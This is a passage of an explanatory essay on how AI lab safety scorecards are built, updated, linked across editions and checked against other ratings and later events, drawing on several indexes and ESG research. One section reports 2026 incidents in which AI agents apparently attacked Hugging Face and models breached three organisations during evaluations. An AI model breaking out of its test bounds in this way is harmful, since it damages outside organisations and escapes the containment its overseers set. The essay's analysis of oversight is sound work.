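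These laws should make one part of the independent testing indicator much easier to score. If a large developer has to describe the role of outside evaluators and its report mentions none, a rater can give a 0 with more confidence. But a summary won't necessarily show how long the evaluators had the model, who paid them, or whether they could publish without approval. A lab could comply fully and still get only 25 under the anchors used for Lab A and Lab B.

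The laws also don't cover much of what scorecards measure. Reports on catastrophic risk won't show how a lab protects users' privacy or whether its employees feel able to raise concerns. The three state laws also require only large developers to summarise their risk assessments and the role of outside evaluators. If Lab A is large enough to be covered and Lab B isn't, only Lab A will have to publish these summaries, so the difference in disclosure between them may grow.

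A scorecard should record which disclosure duties applied to each lab on the cut-off date. If the law required Lab A to report on outside testing and the lab didn't, raters can score that indicator 0 and note the apparent breach. If Lab B also reported nothing but had no such duty, raters should usually leave the indicator as "unknown".

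## Updating the scorecard and measuring change

Suppose the invented Lab A gets 75 for independent testing in April 2026 and a lower score a year later. Readers will assume that Lab A got worse, but there are three other possible reasons:

| Why the score fell | Example at Lab A (invented) | What the publisher should do |
|---|---|---|
| The lab changed | It released a third major model that nobody outside had tested | Lower the new score and leave the old one alone |
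| New evidence appeared about old conduct | A court filing shows that testers had the flagship for 9 days, not 21 | Correct the April 2026 score as well |
| The rubric changed | A 75 now requires four weeks of access | Score the April 2026 evidence again under the new anchors |
| The raters changed | A stricter rater took over | Ask the new rater to score some of last year's evidence |

Whether a change belongs in the first or second row depends on what the score measures. If Lab A publishes a report in 2027 about tests it ran in 2025, it has become more open, so its disclosure score should go up. Its testing practice hasn't changed, and the raters have only learned that their earlier score for it was too low.

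An average across labs can also change when the publisher scores a different set of labs. This had a large effect on the Transparency Index, whose average rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024 and then fell to 40.69 in 2025.

### What moved the Transparency Index

The rubric stayed the same in 2024, so it can't explain the rise in scores. The main change was that companies wrote their own reports. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) found that companies disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators each, which raised the average score by 14.2 points, about two thirds of the total rise. The set of companies also changed, but this probably mattered little, because the eight companies in both editions gained 19 points on average.

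AI21 Labs rose from 25 to 75, although the raters scored it on the same model, Jurassic-2, in both years. OpenAI, also scored on the same model twice, gained 1 point. Because the index measures openness, AI21 Labs's 50-point gain is a real improvement. If the scorecard had rated how well companies build their models, the gain would have reflected only new evidence about past work, since the company had finished building Jurassic-2 before the first edition.

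The fall in 2025 is harder to explain because the indicators, the companies and the rate of participation all changed at once. Wan and colleagues kept only 9 indicators unchanged, derived 36 from old ones and wrote 55 new ones. Five companies left the index and four joined. According to Stanford CRFM, only 30% of the companies the team contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74% in 2024.

The published scores are enough to separate the effect of the line-up from everything else:

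| Companies averaged | Average | Change |
|---|---|---|
| All 14 companies, 2024 scores | 57.9 | |
| The nine that returned, 2024 scores | 55.3 | −2.6 |
| The same nine, 2025 scores | 49.2 | −6.1 |
| All 13 companies, 2025 scores | 40.7 | −8.5 |

About 11 of the 17 points therefore come from changes in which companies the index scored. The five that left had averaged about 63. They included the 2024 leader, a joint project of BigCode, Hugging Face and ServiceNow that had scored 85. The four newcomers (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI) averaged 21.5.

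Mistral accounts for about 4 of the remaining 6 points, because its score fell by 37. But Mistral had stopped writing its own report and switched to a flagship with closed weights, and the indicators were different, so nobody can say how much of the drop each change caused. Scores for the seven companies that wrote their own reports in both years fell by only about 2 points on average, because large gains by IBM and Writer nearly offset losses at the other five.

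Readers can't tell from the published data whether the new rubric raised or lowered scores overall, or by how much, because neither edition scored the same evidence under both sets of indicators. Stricter conditions would have lowered scores, but the raters also made some points easier to earn, for instance by asking for five data sources instead of all of them.

Some companies did become less open. Wan and colleagues list facts that companies disclosed in 2024 but not in 2025. AI21 Labs had given the size of its training data, and OpenAI had named the company that supplied its computing power. Meta had given the number and type of chips it used, but gave only the type for its newer model. These examples are better evidence of a decline than the 17-point fall in the average, but they can't show how large the decline was.

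### Stable indicators and a changing panel

The Future of Life Institute changed its indicators much less between its last two editions. It kept 35 indicators and added two in July 2026, on major safety incidents and military use of AI. Both are in the Current Harms domain, so the other five domains are easier to compare over time.

Even two new indicators can matter when the differences are this small. If a reviewer weights the Current Harms indicators equally and gives a company a C on the seven old ones and an F on the two new ones, the company's domain grade falls from 2.0 to about 1.56, and its overall score falls by 0.07. Google DeepMind's overall score fell by the same amount between December 2025 and July 2026, and OpenAI's fell by 0.03. The new indicators alone could have caused either drop, even if the company had changed nothing. The institute could publish a second overall score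 that leaves out the two new indicators, but its reviewers grade whole domains, so they would have to grade Current Harms twice.

The panel also lost two reviewers and gained one. The new reviewer could grade a few of the December evidence sheets before starting on the new ones, which would show whether they are stricter than the two who left.

SaferAI, by contrast, applies the same 65 criteria and seven levels each time a company updates its safety framework. A score can therefore change only because the text changed or because a rater read it differently, and anyone can compare the old and new passages. SaferAI's first ratings are an exception, because they used a different method. The disadvantage of fixed criteria is that they can't account for a danger nobody had thought of when SaferAI wrote them.

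### Weakened pause pledges

A lab's score should fall when it weakens or withdraws a promise, as Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta did with their pledges to pause development. Some of them now make a pause depend on what competitors do. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers called this a "moving goalpost".

Version 3 of Anthropic's policy, from February 2026, is the best-known case. Under it, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. A simple set of anchors for pause commitments would register the change:

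- 0: the lab makes no commitment to pause.
- 50: the lab commits to pause at a stated danger line, but only under conditions that depend on other companies.
- 100: the lab commits to pause at a stated danger line whatever other companies do.

Anthropic's old policy would probably get 100 and its new one 50. The evidence record would quote both versions, and the publisher would give "the lab changed" as the cause of the drop. The old score would stand, because the promise was in force at the time.

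A total score can hide such a change. The Future of Life Institute gave Anthropic an overall grade of C+ in both December 2025 and July 2026, although its first recommendation to the company is to reverse the change to its pause commitments. Losing a full letter grade on Safety Frameworks would have lowered the overall score by only 0.17. Reviewers may also have given credit for other parts of the policy, such as its commitment to third-party audits. To know whether labs are keeping their promises, readers have to look at the individual indicator.

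Raters should also be careful about what they count as a new pledge. Anthropic and OpenAI have both endorsed the option of slowing or pausing development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive has said that he would support a pause. But the Future of Life Institute points out that all three statements depend on several companies in several countries stopping at the same time, on identical and verifiable terms. None of them defines what would trigger a pause or who would decide when it was over. On the anchors above, an endorsement like this earns nothing by itself, because the lab hasn't committed to stop at any particular point.

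If a lab drops its pledge to pause but later pauses anyway, it should get credit under practice, and its score for promises should stay low.

### When an anchor ages

The anchors for independent testing require that testers have at least two weeks with the flagship model. That may have been enough for a chatbot released in 2024, but it may not be enough to find out what a model like Anthropic's Mythos can do. According to the Future of Life Institute, Mythos found thousands of unknown software vulnerabilities and wrote working attacks without human guidance, sometimes for under $50 a run.

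The publisher has to choose what to hold constant. With *constant descriptions*, a 75 always requires the same two weeks of testing. Scores from different years are easy to compare because a lab's score changes only when the lab does more or less testing. But as models become more capable, a 75 no longer means that the testing was good enough.

With *constant adequacy*, a 75 always means that the testing was good enough for the models of the time. If the publisher raised the requirement to four weeks in 2027 and eight in 2028, a lab that kept giving testers three weeks would lose points without changing its practice. That drop is the right warning for somebody worried about accidents, but it makes the trend depend on the publisher's opinion of how much testing is enough. Experts disagree about that, and a publisher could make the whole industry look worse just by becoming more worried.

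One partial solution is to write a requirement that stays the same from year to year but sets a higher standard for more dangerous models. For example, the anchor for 75 could require two weeks normally, and six weeks if any published test shows that the model can break into well-defended computers on its own. The condition shouldn't depend only on the lab's own tests, because then a lab could get the easier standard by not testing very thoroughly.

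No publisher can foresee every new danger, so some anchors will need rewriting. During the changeover, it is probably best to print scores under both the old and new anchors. For example, Lab A might get "50 under the 2027 anchors (75 under the 2026 anchors)". Readers can then see that Lab A is doing as much as before, but that this is no longer enough.

A publisher should add a correction to old scores when the scorecard was wrong from the start, but not when it has only become outdated. The first two Transparency Indexes gave a point for vague descriptions of capabilities, which were as useless in 2023 as they are now, so the old scores were too high on that indicator. By contrast, an indicator on "agent protocols" (standards that let AI systems work with other software and with each other) covers something that barely existed when the series began.

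### Linking two editions

When a publisher changes the rubric, it can link the two editions by scoring the same labs on the same evidence under both versions. Suppose Lab A's total was 60 in April 2026. The publisher writes a new rubric, applies it to the April 2026 evidence, and gets 45. In April 2027, Lab A gets 50 under the new rubric. Lab A has therefore risen by 5 points, from 45 to 50. Its headline score still falls by 10, from 60 to 50, because the new rubric lowered its 2026 score by 15.

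The same method can separate all four causes if the publisher changes one thing at a time:

| What the raters scored | Lab A's total | Change | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| The published April 2026 score | 60 | | |
| The same evidence and rubric, with the new raters | 58 | −2 | Raters |
| The same evidence, with the new rubric | 45 | −13 | Rubric |
| April 2026 again, with documents that surfaced later | 42 | −3 | New evidence about old conduct |
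| Lab A's conduct up to April 2027 | 50 | +8 | The lab |

In this version, Lab A improved by 8 points, not 5, because the later documents showed that it had started from a lower level.

The publisher should link old and new scores separately for each lab, because new requirements usually affect some labs more than others. Suppose the new rubric lowers Lab A's score by 15 points and Lab B's by 5, an average of 10. If Lab A scored 60 under the old rubric and now scores 50, subtracting the average from its old score would make it seem unchanged. Subtracting its own 15 points gives 45, which shows that it improved by 5. An average correction is safe only for the average score of the same group of labs.

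The two rubrics can also give different results for how much a lab improved. For example, Lab A might have spent the year on practices that earn points only under the old rubric. If the publisher has the resources, it should score the April 2027 evidence under the old rubric too. A higher score under both rubrics is good evidence that the lab improved. If Lab A's score rises under one and falls under the other, the publisher should report both results and not claim that the lab improved or declined overall.

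Linking is difficult if the new indicators cover things that nobody recorded the year before. Most of the Transparency Index's 2025 indicators are new, and companies' 2024 reports don't contain the information needed to score them. The team could compare companies on the 9 unchanged indicators, but those can explain a fall of at most 9 points, and Mistral's score fell by 37. A publisher planning a big revision should therefore ask some of the new questions a year early, without counting them toward the score, or keep asking some old questions for a year after it stops counting them.

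Frequent small revisions can be as hard to follow as one big one, because each revision needs its own link between old and new scores, and the errors add up. But an index can change and still be useful. Bommasani and colleagues give the example of the Human Development Index, which compares countries' living standards. Its publishers changed it several times in the 1990s and 2000s, largely in response to academic criticism, and it remains one of the best-known measures of development.

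### Labs that write to the rubric

Once a lab knows what earns points, it will try to earn them, which is often what the publisher wants. Bommasani and colleagues describe an audit that found that three companies' face recognition systems worked much less well for some demographic groups than for others. A year later, a second audit found that the gaps in those three systems had shrunk considerably, while two systems that hadn't been in the first audit had gaps about as large as the original ones. The three companies may well have been trying to improve their audit results, but the audit measured the harm itself, so users benefited.

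A disclosure index rates what companies write about themselves. IBM's score on the Transparency Index rose from 64 to 95 in 2025. IBM modelled its answers on the raters' examples, but the answers contained information that few companies give. For example, IBM estimated that its flagship model cost $10 million to build, including $4 million for processing data, and only Writer disclosed a comparable figure. IBM earned the points fairly, because the index aims to get companies to publish this kind of information.

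A scorecard is flawed if a lab can earn points with text alone. Wan and colleagues found that answers had become longer over the years, partly because companies now explain why they aren't disclosing something. In 2024, AI21 Labs gave figures for the energy and carbon emissions from training its model. In 2025, it wrote instead that its computing providers have sustainability programmes. A rater who checked only for a paragraph on the environment would have found one in both years.

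Scorecards of practice are more exposed to this than disclosure indexes. Suppose the rubric gives 75 for "a risk committee that can stop a release", and Lab B's next policy announces a committee in those words. Raters can check in several ways whether it exists:

- *Look for traces.* A working committee has members, meeting dates and decisions. Lab B could say how many releases the committee has reviewed and whether it delayed or changed any of them, without revealing anything about the models.
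- *Look for consequences.* The Future of Life Institute criticises xAI because no procedure connects a breach of its danger thresholds to a decision about release. A threshold like that looks good in a document but doesn't bind anyone.
- *Ask something that isn't in the rubric.* A lab with a real committee can easily say who replaces the chair during an absence. A lab that copied the rubric's wording will have to invent an answer.
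- *Wait.* The raters can give credit for the promise immediately and hold back credit for the practice until Lab B has released a major model under the new policy.

Matching words are a reason to look more closely but don't prove anything, since a lab that sincerely adopts a recommendation may use the publisher's wording. If the raters find no traces of the practice, they should score the promise alone and mark the practice "unknown".

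Publishing the rubric and varying the follow-up questions is better than keeping the rubric secret. A secret rubric would be harder to game, but labs couldn't use it to improve and readers couldn't check the scores.

### A procedure for updates

The publisher reviews every lab at fixed times, using the same cut-off date for all. The Future of Life Institute does this twice a year, and the Transparency Index now does it roughly once a year. For most publishers, revising the rubric once a year is probably enough, even if scores come out more often. The publisher should finish any revisions before it collects evidence, so that it can't adjust the rubric to suit the answers. The Transparency Index followed this order in 2025, with indicators designed and reviewed from January to April and company reports due in May and June. The results appeared in December, when some of the models were already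 out of date.

**Reviews after an event.** Some changes shouldn't wait for the next edition. Anthropic's new policy came out in February 2026, and the Future of Life Institute's next grades appeared in July. The publisher can list in advance the events that trigger a review:

- a new major model;
- a new version of a safety policy;
- a serious incident;
- credible new evidence about past conduct.

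The raters then re-score only the indicators that the event affects, within a month or so, and publish the result as a dated interim score. They shouldn't update the ranking until the next scheduled review, because an earlier update would compare one lab's new score with the others' older ones. They should also apply the triggers to every lab. Otherwise, the labs that reporters write about most will get the most reviews, and a lab with less coverage could keep a score that is too high for longer.

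Evidence about a policy expires when the lab replaces the policy. Evidence about a practice needs a time limit, such as two years for the structure of a board, or one year for outside testing, as the anchors already specify. If nothing replaces the expired evidence, the score becomes "unknown", not 0. The publisher should keep showing the last known score and its date, as in "unknown (75 in April 2026)", so that a lab can't get rid of a bad score by saying nothing until the evidence expires.

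**A public change log.** Each entry gives the date, the old and new scores, and which of the four causes applies. Here are three invented entries:

| Date | Indicator | Old | New | Cause and reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 June 2026 | Lab A, independent testing | 75 | 50 | The lab changed: it released a third major model without outside tests |
| 8 August 2026 | Lab B, independent testing | 25 | 50 | New evidence: the testers confirmed three weeks of testing in February; April score also corrected |
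| 15 January 2027 | All labs, independent testing | – | – | The rubric changed: 75 now requires four weeks; linked scores for April 2026 published |

The log should also record mistakes and corrections. Wan and colleagues' paper gives Anthropic's 2025 score as 46 in one place and 43 in another, and Meta's as 31 and 28. The lower figures are probably left over from an earlier draft, since the higher ones fit the published average, but a reader has to add up all 13 scores to see which ones fit.

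## Checking scores against other scorecards and later events

SaferAI puts Meta one point ahead of Google DeepMind, but AI Lab Watch put Google DeepMind far ahead, and the Future of Life Institute also ranks Google DeepMind higher. A reader can't call any of these rankings a mistake without first finding out why they differ.

### Testing SaferAI's explanation

Stelling and colleagues attribute the difference to SaferAI reading only the frameworks. They also point to Meta's more explicit commitments on modelling risks and monitoring models after release.

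AI Lab Watch's own numbers support the general point. AI Lab Watch published a weight for each category, so anyone can work out how much each one added to Google DeepMind's lead in July 2025:

| Category | Weight | Google DeepMind | Meta | Points added to the lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 27% | 29% | 1% | 7.6 |
| Boosting safety research | 14% | 56% | 28% | 3.9 |
| Planning | 6% | 26% | 0% | 1.6 |
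| Scheming risk prevention | 21% | 8% | 2% | 1.3 |
| Risk information sharing | 8% | 13% | 0% | 1.0 |
| Preparation for extreme security | 12% | 5% | 0% | 0.6 |
| Misuse prevention | 12% | 4% | 0% | 0.5 |

Risk assessment and safety research make up about 70% of the lead. They mostly reflect the tests a company has run and the papers it has published, which SaferAI doesn't count.

The Future of Life Institute's grades also support scope as the explanation for the disagreement. If scope is the reason, Google DeepMind and Meta should be closer on safety frameworks than on most other topics. In July 2026, the institute gave Google DeepMind a C for Safety Frameworks and Meta a C-, one step apart. They were four steps apart on Current Harms and Information Sharing.

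The more specific explanation, that Meta scores higher because it has better commitments on risk modelling and monitoring, fits the scores less well. Meta may well have better commitments on both, but they don't account for its higher total. SaferAI counts risk modelling under risk identification, where Meta leads by only 1 point, and monitoring under risk treatment, where Google DeepMind leads by 7. Meta's overall lead comes from risk analysis, where it is 6 points ahead, and governance, where it is 3 points ahead.

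Meta's overall lead is also small, at about 0.75 points before rounding. If SaferAI gave risk treatment more than about 32% of the total instead of 25%, and split the rest equally, Google DeepMind would be ahead. No reweighting could put Meta ahead on AI Lab Watch, because Google DeepMind beats it in all seven categories. SaferAI's result is best read as a tie, whereas AI Lab Watch puts Google DeepMind 16 points ahead.

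Scores on individual dimensions can also change a lot between editions. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute (2025) published risk identification scores of 33% for Meta and 17% for Google DeepMind, under the same headings that SaferAI uses. In SaferAI's later paper, the scores are 23% and 22%. Either the frameworks or the raters' reading of them changed in between.

### How independent the scorecards are

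Five companies appear on all three scorecards:

| Company | SaferAI | AI Lab Watch, July 2025 | Future of Life Institute, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1st | 1st | 1st |
| OpenAI | 2nd | 3rd | 2nd |
| Google DeepMind | 4th | 2nd | 3rd |
| Meta | 3rd | 4th | 4th |
| xAI | 5th | 5th | 5th |

*Spearman's rank correlation* measures how closely two orderings match. It is 1 for identical orders, −1 for opposite ones, and around 0 for unrelated ones:

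rank correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences in rank) ÷ (n × (n² − 1))

Here n is the number of companies. The SaferAI and Future of Life Institute rankings differ only in the order of Google DeepMind and Meta, so the squared differences add up to 2 and the correlation is 1 − 12 ÷ 120, or 0.9. The correlation is also 0.9 between AI Lab Watch and the Future of Life Institute, and 0.7 between AI Lab Watch and SaferAI. These correlations are high, but with only five companies, a random ordering would produce one of 0.9 or more one time in 24.

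The scorecards also share material. The Future of Life Institute takes its four Safety Frameworks indicators, and the evidence for them, from SaferAI, though the institute's own reviewers do the scoring. The institute reuses AI Lab Watch's list of publications for one indicator in Existential Safety. If reviewers weight the indicators within each domain equally, the borrowed material affects about 21% of the overall score. When the institute and SaferAI agree about a framework, they have read largely the same evidence, so a passage that SaferAI missed could easily be missing from both assessments.

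The agreement doesn't depend on the two domains with borrowed material. Averaging the letter grades for the other four domains puts the five companies in the same order. However, all three publishers still rely heavily on what the companies choose to release.

### Splitting disagreement into scope, measurement and weights

ESG ratings disagree in similar ways, and they cover enough companies to study the disagreement properly. *Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) compared six agencies' ratings of the same 924 companies in 2014. Correlations between pairs of agencies averaged 0.54 and ranged from 0.38 to 0.71. Credit ratings correlate at 0.99, but they have a much clearer target, the probability of default.

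Berg and colleagues separate three sources of disagreement:

- **Scope:** one agency rates lobbying and another ignores it.
- **Measurement:** both rate labour practices, but one looks at staff turnover and the other counts court cases.
- **Weights:** both measure the same things but disagree about how much each one matters.

"Aggregate Confusion" sorted the agencies' 709 indicators into 64 categories, creating a category whenever at least two agencies had an indicator on the same topic. It averaged each agency's indicators within a category to get a category score, then used regression to estimate the weights that best reproduced each agency's published ratings. The estimated weights explained 79% to 99% of the variation in those ratings, so the reconstructed ratings used in the last step closely resembled the real ones.

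That step splits the difference between two ratings of one company. Suppose two invented publishers rate the invented Lab A, and each covers one topic that the other leaves out:

| | Publisher X | Publisher Y |
|---|---|---|
| Outside testing | 75 (weight 60%) | 50 (weight 20%) |
| Governance | 40 (weight 20%) | 40 (weight 60%) |
| Security | 60 (weight 20%) | – |
| Information sharing | – | 80 (weight 20%) |
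| **Total** | **65** | **50** |

The difference is 15 points. For scope, compare the topics that only one publisher covers. Security adds 12 points to X's total and information sharing adds 16 to Y's, so scope contributes −4. For measurement, give both publishers the same weights on the shared topics, here the average of 40% each. X's score for outside testing is 25 points higher, so measurement contributes 10. The remaining 9 points come from weights, because X puts more weight on the topic where Lab A does well. (Berg and colleagues estimate the common weights jointly for each pair of agencies instead of averaging them.)

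Repeating this for every company shows that, across all pairs of agencies, measurement accounted for 56% of the variation in the differences, scope for 38% and weights for 6%.

The shares behind these averages vary widely between pairs of raters. Scope accounted for 81% of the disagreement between KLD and MSCI, and measurement for 17%, presumably because these two ratings from the same provider share data but cover different topics. Between Moody's and Refinitiv, measurement accounted for 79%. An alternative calculation made scope as important as measurement, but weights played a minor role under both methods.

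Agencies can measure the same thing differently even when the question sounds simple. Their scores for whether a company separates the jobs of chair and chief executive correlated at only 0.59. On lobbying, the scores from Sustainalytics and Moody's were negatively correlated, so a company that scored well with one tended to score badly with the other.

In a working version of the paper, Berg, Koelbel and Rigobon (2020) also rebuilt the agencies' ratings with the same scope and weights, and the ratings agreed more. This is an argument for publishing scope and weights. But Berg, Jay and colleagues (2023) oppose making every agency use one standard, because this would lock in an imperfect measure that companies could manipulate. They also think ESG scores contain a real signal despite the disagreement, especially about stock returns.

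### What the same analysis of lab scorecards would need

An analyst couldn't copy this study directly, because estimating dozens of weights requires data on hundreds of companies, and only five labs appear on all three scorecards. But SaferAI and AI Lab Watch publish their weights, so the analyst could compare those two scorecards with arithmetic alone.

The Future of Life Institute's scorecard is harder to include because its reviewers choose their own weights and the institute publishes grades only for whole domains. The institute could fix this by also asking reviewers for a quick score on each indicator.

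The scores would also have to cover the same period. Berg and colleagues used ratings from a single year. Stein-Perlman stopped maintaining AI Lab Watch in September 2025, but the institute's latest evidence runs to June 2026. Some of the difference between those two scorecards therefore comes from changes at the labs.

The hardest part of decomposing lab scores would be agreeing on categories. AI Lab Watch gave Meta 1% for assessing risks, while SaferAI gives it 27% for risk analysis and evaluation. This gap counts as a difference in measurement if the analyst puts both scores in one category, but as a difference in scope if the analyst separates what labs promise from what they do. Berg and colleagues acknowledge that if they had matched only identical indicators, all the disagreement would have counted as scope. Anyone who decomposes lab scores should use at least two sets of categories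 and publish both results.

The analyst should also check for a *halo effect*, in which a rater's general opinion of a company affects its scores on unrelated topics. Berg and colleagues found that the effect explained about 15% of the variation in category scores, after accounting for the company and the category. They suggest it may arise because analysts specialise in companies instead of topics.

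In December 2025, the Future of Life Institute gave Anthropic the best score in all six domains. Anthropic may have earned those scores, but a halo effect would produce the same pattern. The institute could test for a halo effect using its confidential grades. One is likely if reviewers who are unusually generous to Anthropic in one domain are also unusually generous to it in others, but not to other companies.

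### The 2026 break-ins

Agreement between raters can't show that a score predicts anything, so scores also need to be compared with later events. OpenAI and Anthropic had the two highest overall scores in the July 2026 AI Safety Index, and both reported security incidents involving their models that summer. OpenAI concluded in *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) that its agents had probably attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured evaluations, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

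Suppose such cases eventually turned up at all four of the index's top-ranked companies and at none of the other five. If every company were equally likely to be among the four with cases, the chance of this exact pattern would be 1 in 126. The link between scores and incidents would easily be statistically significant, but it still wouldn't show that a high score means more danger.

A break-in reaches the news only if a model is capable of it, has the opportunity, and somebody notices and reports it. Companies with high scores may have more capable models and may test them more. They may also monitor those tests more closely and be more willing to publish bad news. The two invented labs show how much this can distort the record:

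| | Lab A | Lab B |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking tests run in a year | 2,000 | 100 |
| Tests in which the model broke into an outside system | 4 (0.2%) | 2 (2%) |
| Break-ins the lab noticed | 3 | 1 |
| Break-ins the lab reported | 3 | 0 |

Lab A has three recorded incidents and Lab B has none, although a break-in is ten times as likely in each of Lab B's tests.

Extensive testing doesn't excuse the incidents, which affected real organisations. A lab that runs thousands of hacking tests needs stronger barriers around them. Raters should lower the lab's containment score, even if it keeps a high score for testing and disclosure.

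The index's individual grades were a better warning than its ranking. The most relevant indicator is probably the one on monitoring and controlling models inside the company, which is part of the Existential Safety domain. No company scored above a D+ in that domain, but someone who read only the ranking might have expected the top companies to avoid such failures.

The index stopped collecting evidence on 3 June, but the evaluations that Anthropic disclosed went back to April. Any break-in before 3 June is new evidence about earlier conduct, so it can't show whether the score predicted later events.

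### FutureSearch's forecast

FutureSearch's *Top Frontier AI Labs and Models in 2026* attempts a real prediction, though about the quality of companies' AI systems and not their safety. The forecasting company ranked five labs on five factors and averaged the ranks:

| Company | Model quality | Data | Computing power | Talent | R&D automation | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 2 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 2.0 |
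| Anthropic | 1 | 5 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 2.6 |
| OpenAI | 3 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2.8 |
| Meta | 5 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 3.6 |
| xAI | 4 | 4 | 2 | 5 | 5 | 4.0 |

Google has the best average, but the author predicted that Anthropic would lead at the end of 2026, because he gives more weight to talent and to the use of AI in a lab's own research. He doesn't say how much more. Anthropic's average would pass Google's only if each of these two factors counted more than 1.75 times as much as each of the others.

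The averages also don't show how far apart the labs are. The author calls Anthropic, Google and OpenAI "effectively tied" on model quality but ranks them 1, 2 and 3. If each got a 2 instead, OpenAI would average 2.6 and Anthropic 2.8, so they would swap places. Google's "utterly dominant" position in data puts it only one rank above Meta.

A company's average rank can change when trailing companies are removed from the table. Without Meta and xAI, Anthropic would be third instead of fifth on data and computing power. Its average would improve to 1.8 while Google's stayed at 2.0, which would put Anthropic first even though neither company had changed.

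The forecast is for the end of 2026, so its outcome is still unknown in October. In August, Axios' *Musk and Zuck make AI comebacks* (2026) described an industry dominated by OpenAI and Anthropic, with Meta and SpaceX, the company behind Grok, closing the gap. This fits the author's pick of Anthropic better than it fits the average, which put Google first. The low rankings for xAI and Meta now look less likely to hold, although the author warned that xAI's new funding could quickly change the picture.

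In an analysis reported by Fortune (2026), the British company Zeki Data concluded that OpenAI and Anthropic were gaining in the market for AI talent while Google DeepMind and, to some extent, Meta were struggling. That matches the order of FutureSearch's talent ranking. But FutureSearch had also called OpenAI's loss of staff the company's "most underappreciated risk", and Zeki Data's analysis gives no sign that this loss has continued.

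People may still disagree in January 2027 about who won, because the forecast includes no way to measure which lab is best "overall in AI, broadly construed". Naming a public benchmark and a date would have settled this in advance.

### Designing a fair test

A publisher that wants to know whether its scores predict anything should list the outcomes it will count before it publishes the scores. People who weren't on the scoring panel should then judge the outcomes without seeing the scores. For example:

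| What the score measures | Outcome over the next six months | How it handles exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping promises | Share of dated commitments that the lab met | Counts only commitments that fell due |
| Safeguards | Share of 500 standard attacks that succeeded on its flagship model | Every lab faces the same attacks |
| Containing tests | Break-ins per 1,000 hacking tests | Divides by the number of tests |

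The first two outcomes are the most useful because outsiders can observe them without relying on labs to report their own failures. xAI's missing model card for Grok 4, for instance, would have counted as a broken commitment whether or not xAI mentioned it. Measuring the third outcome requires labs to say how many tests they ran and how well their monitoring works. A publisher could ask about both in its survey and record "unknown" for labs that don't answer.

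The score and the outcome it is tested against must not contain the same facts. The Future of Life Institute's index now includes an indicator for major safety incidents, so a lab's past incidents affect its score. If a lab has recurring incidents, the index would appear to predict them, when its score may only reflect the earlier ones. The publisher should leave this indicator out of the test, or check whether the full score predicts better than past incidents alone. It should make the same comparison with company size and model capability.

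Even a well-designed test has little power with nine labs. A rank correlation has to reach about 0.7 in either direction to be significant at the 5% level, meaning that chance alone would produce one that strong no more than about 5% of the time. If high scores are supposed to predict fewer incidents, the publisher would need a correlation of about −0.7, so a lab's rank by fewest incidents could typically differ from its rank by score by only about two places. If the true correlation were 0.5 in size, which would be quite useful, the test would detect it only about one time in five. A result that isn't significant is therefore very weak evidence that the scores don't work.

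Pooling several editions helps, but less than the number of extra scores suggests, because labs' rankings can change little between editions. For the seven companies in both the July 2025 and July 2026 editions from the Future of Life Institute, the rank correlation between the two is 0.89. Pooling four editions of nine labs would give 36 pairs of scores and outcomes. If a lab's scores correlate at about 0.9 from one edition to another and its outcomes at 0.5, those 36 pairs contain roughly as much information as 15 unrelated ones. The correlation between scores and outcomes would then need to reach about 0.5 to be statistically significant at the 5% level, compared with 0.33 for 36 unrelated pairs.

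Publishers can also use the pooled data to compare each lab with its own past. If Lab A's score for safeguards rises by 20 points, attacks on its next model should succeed less often. This comparison removes the effect of lasting differences between companies, such as size or willingness to disclose, although the new model may also be more capable. Publishers should record when each lab received its score, because a lab with a low score may fix the problem before the follow-up period ends. The low score would then look like a failed prediction even if it had prompted the improvement.
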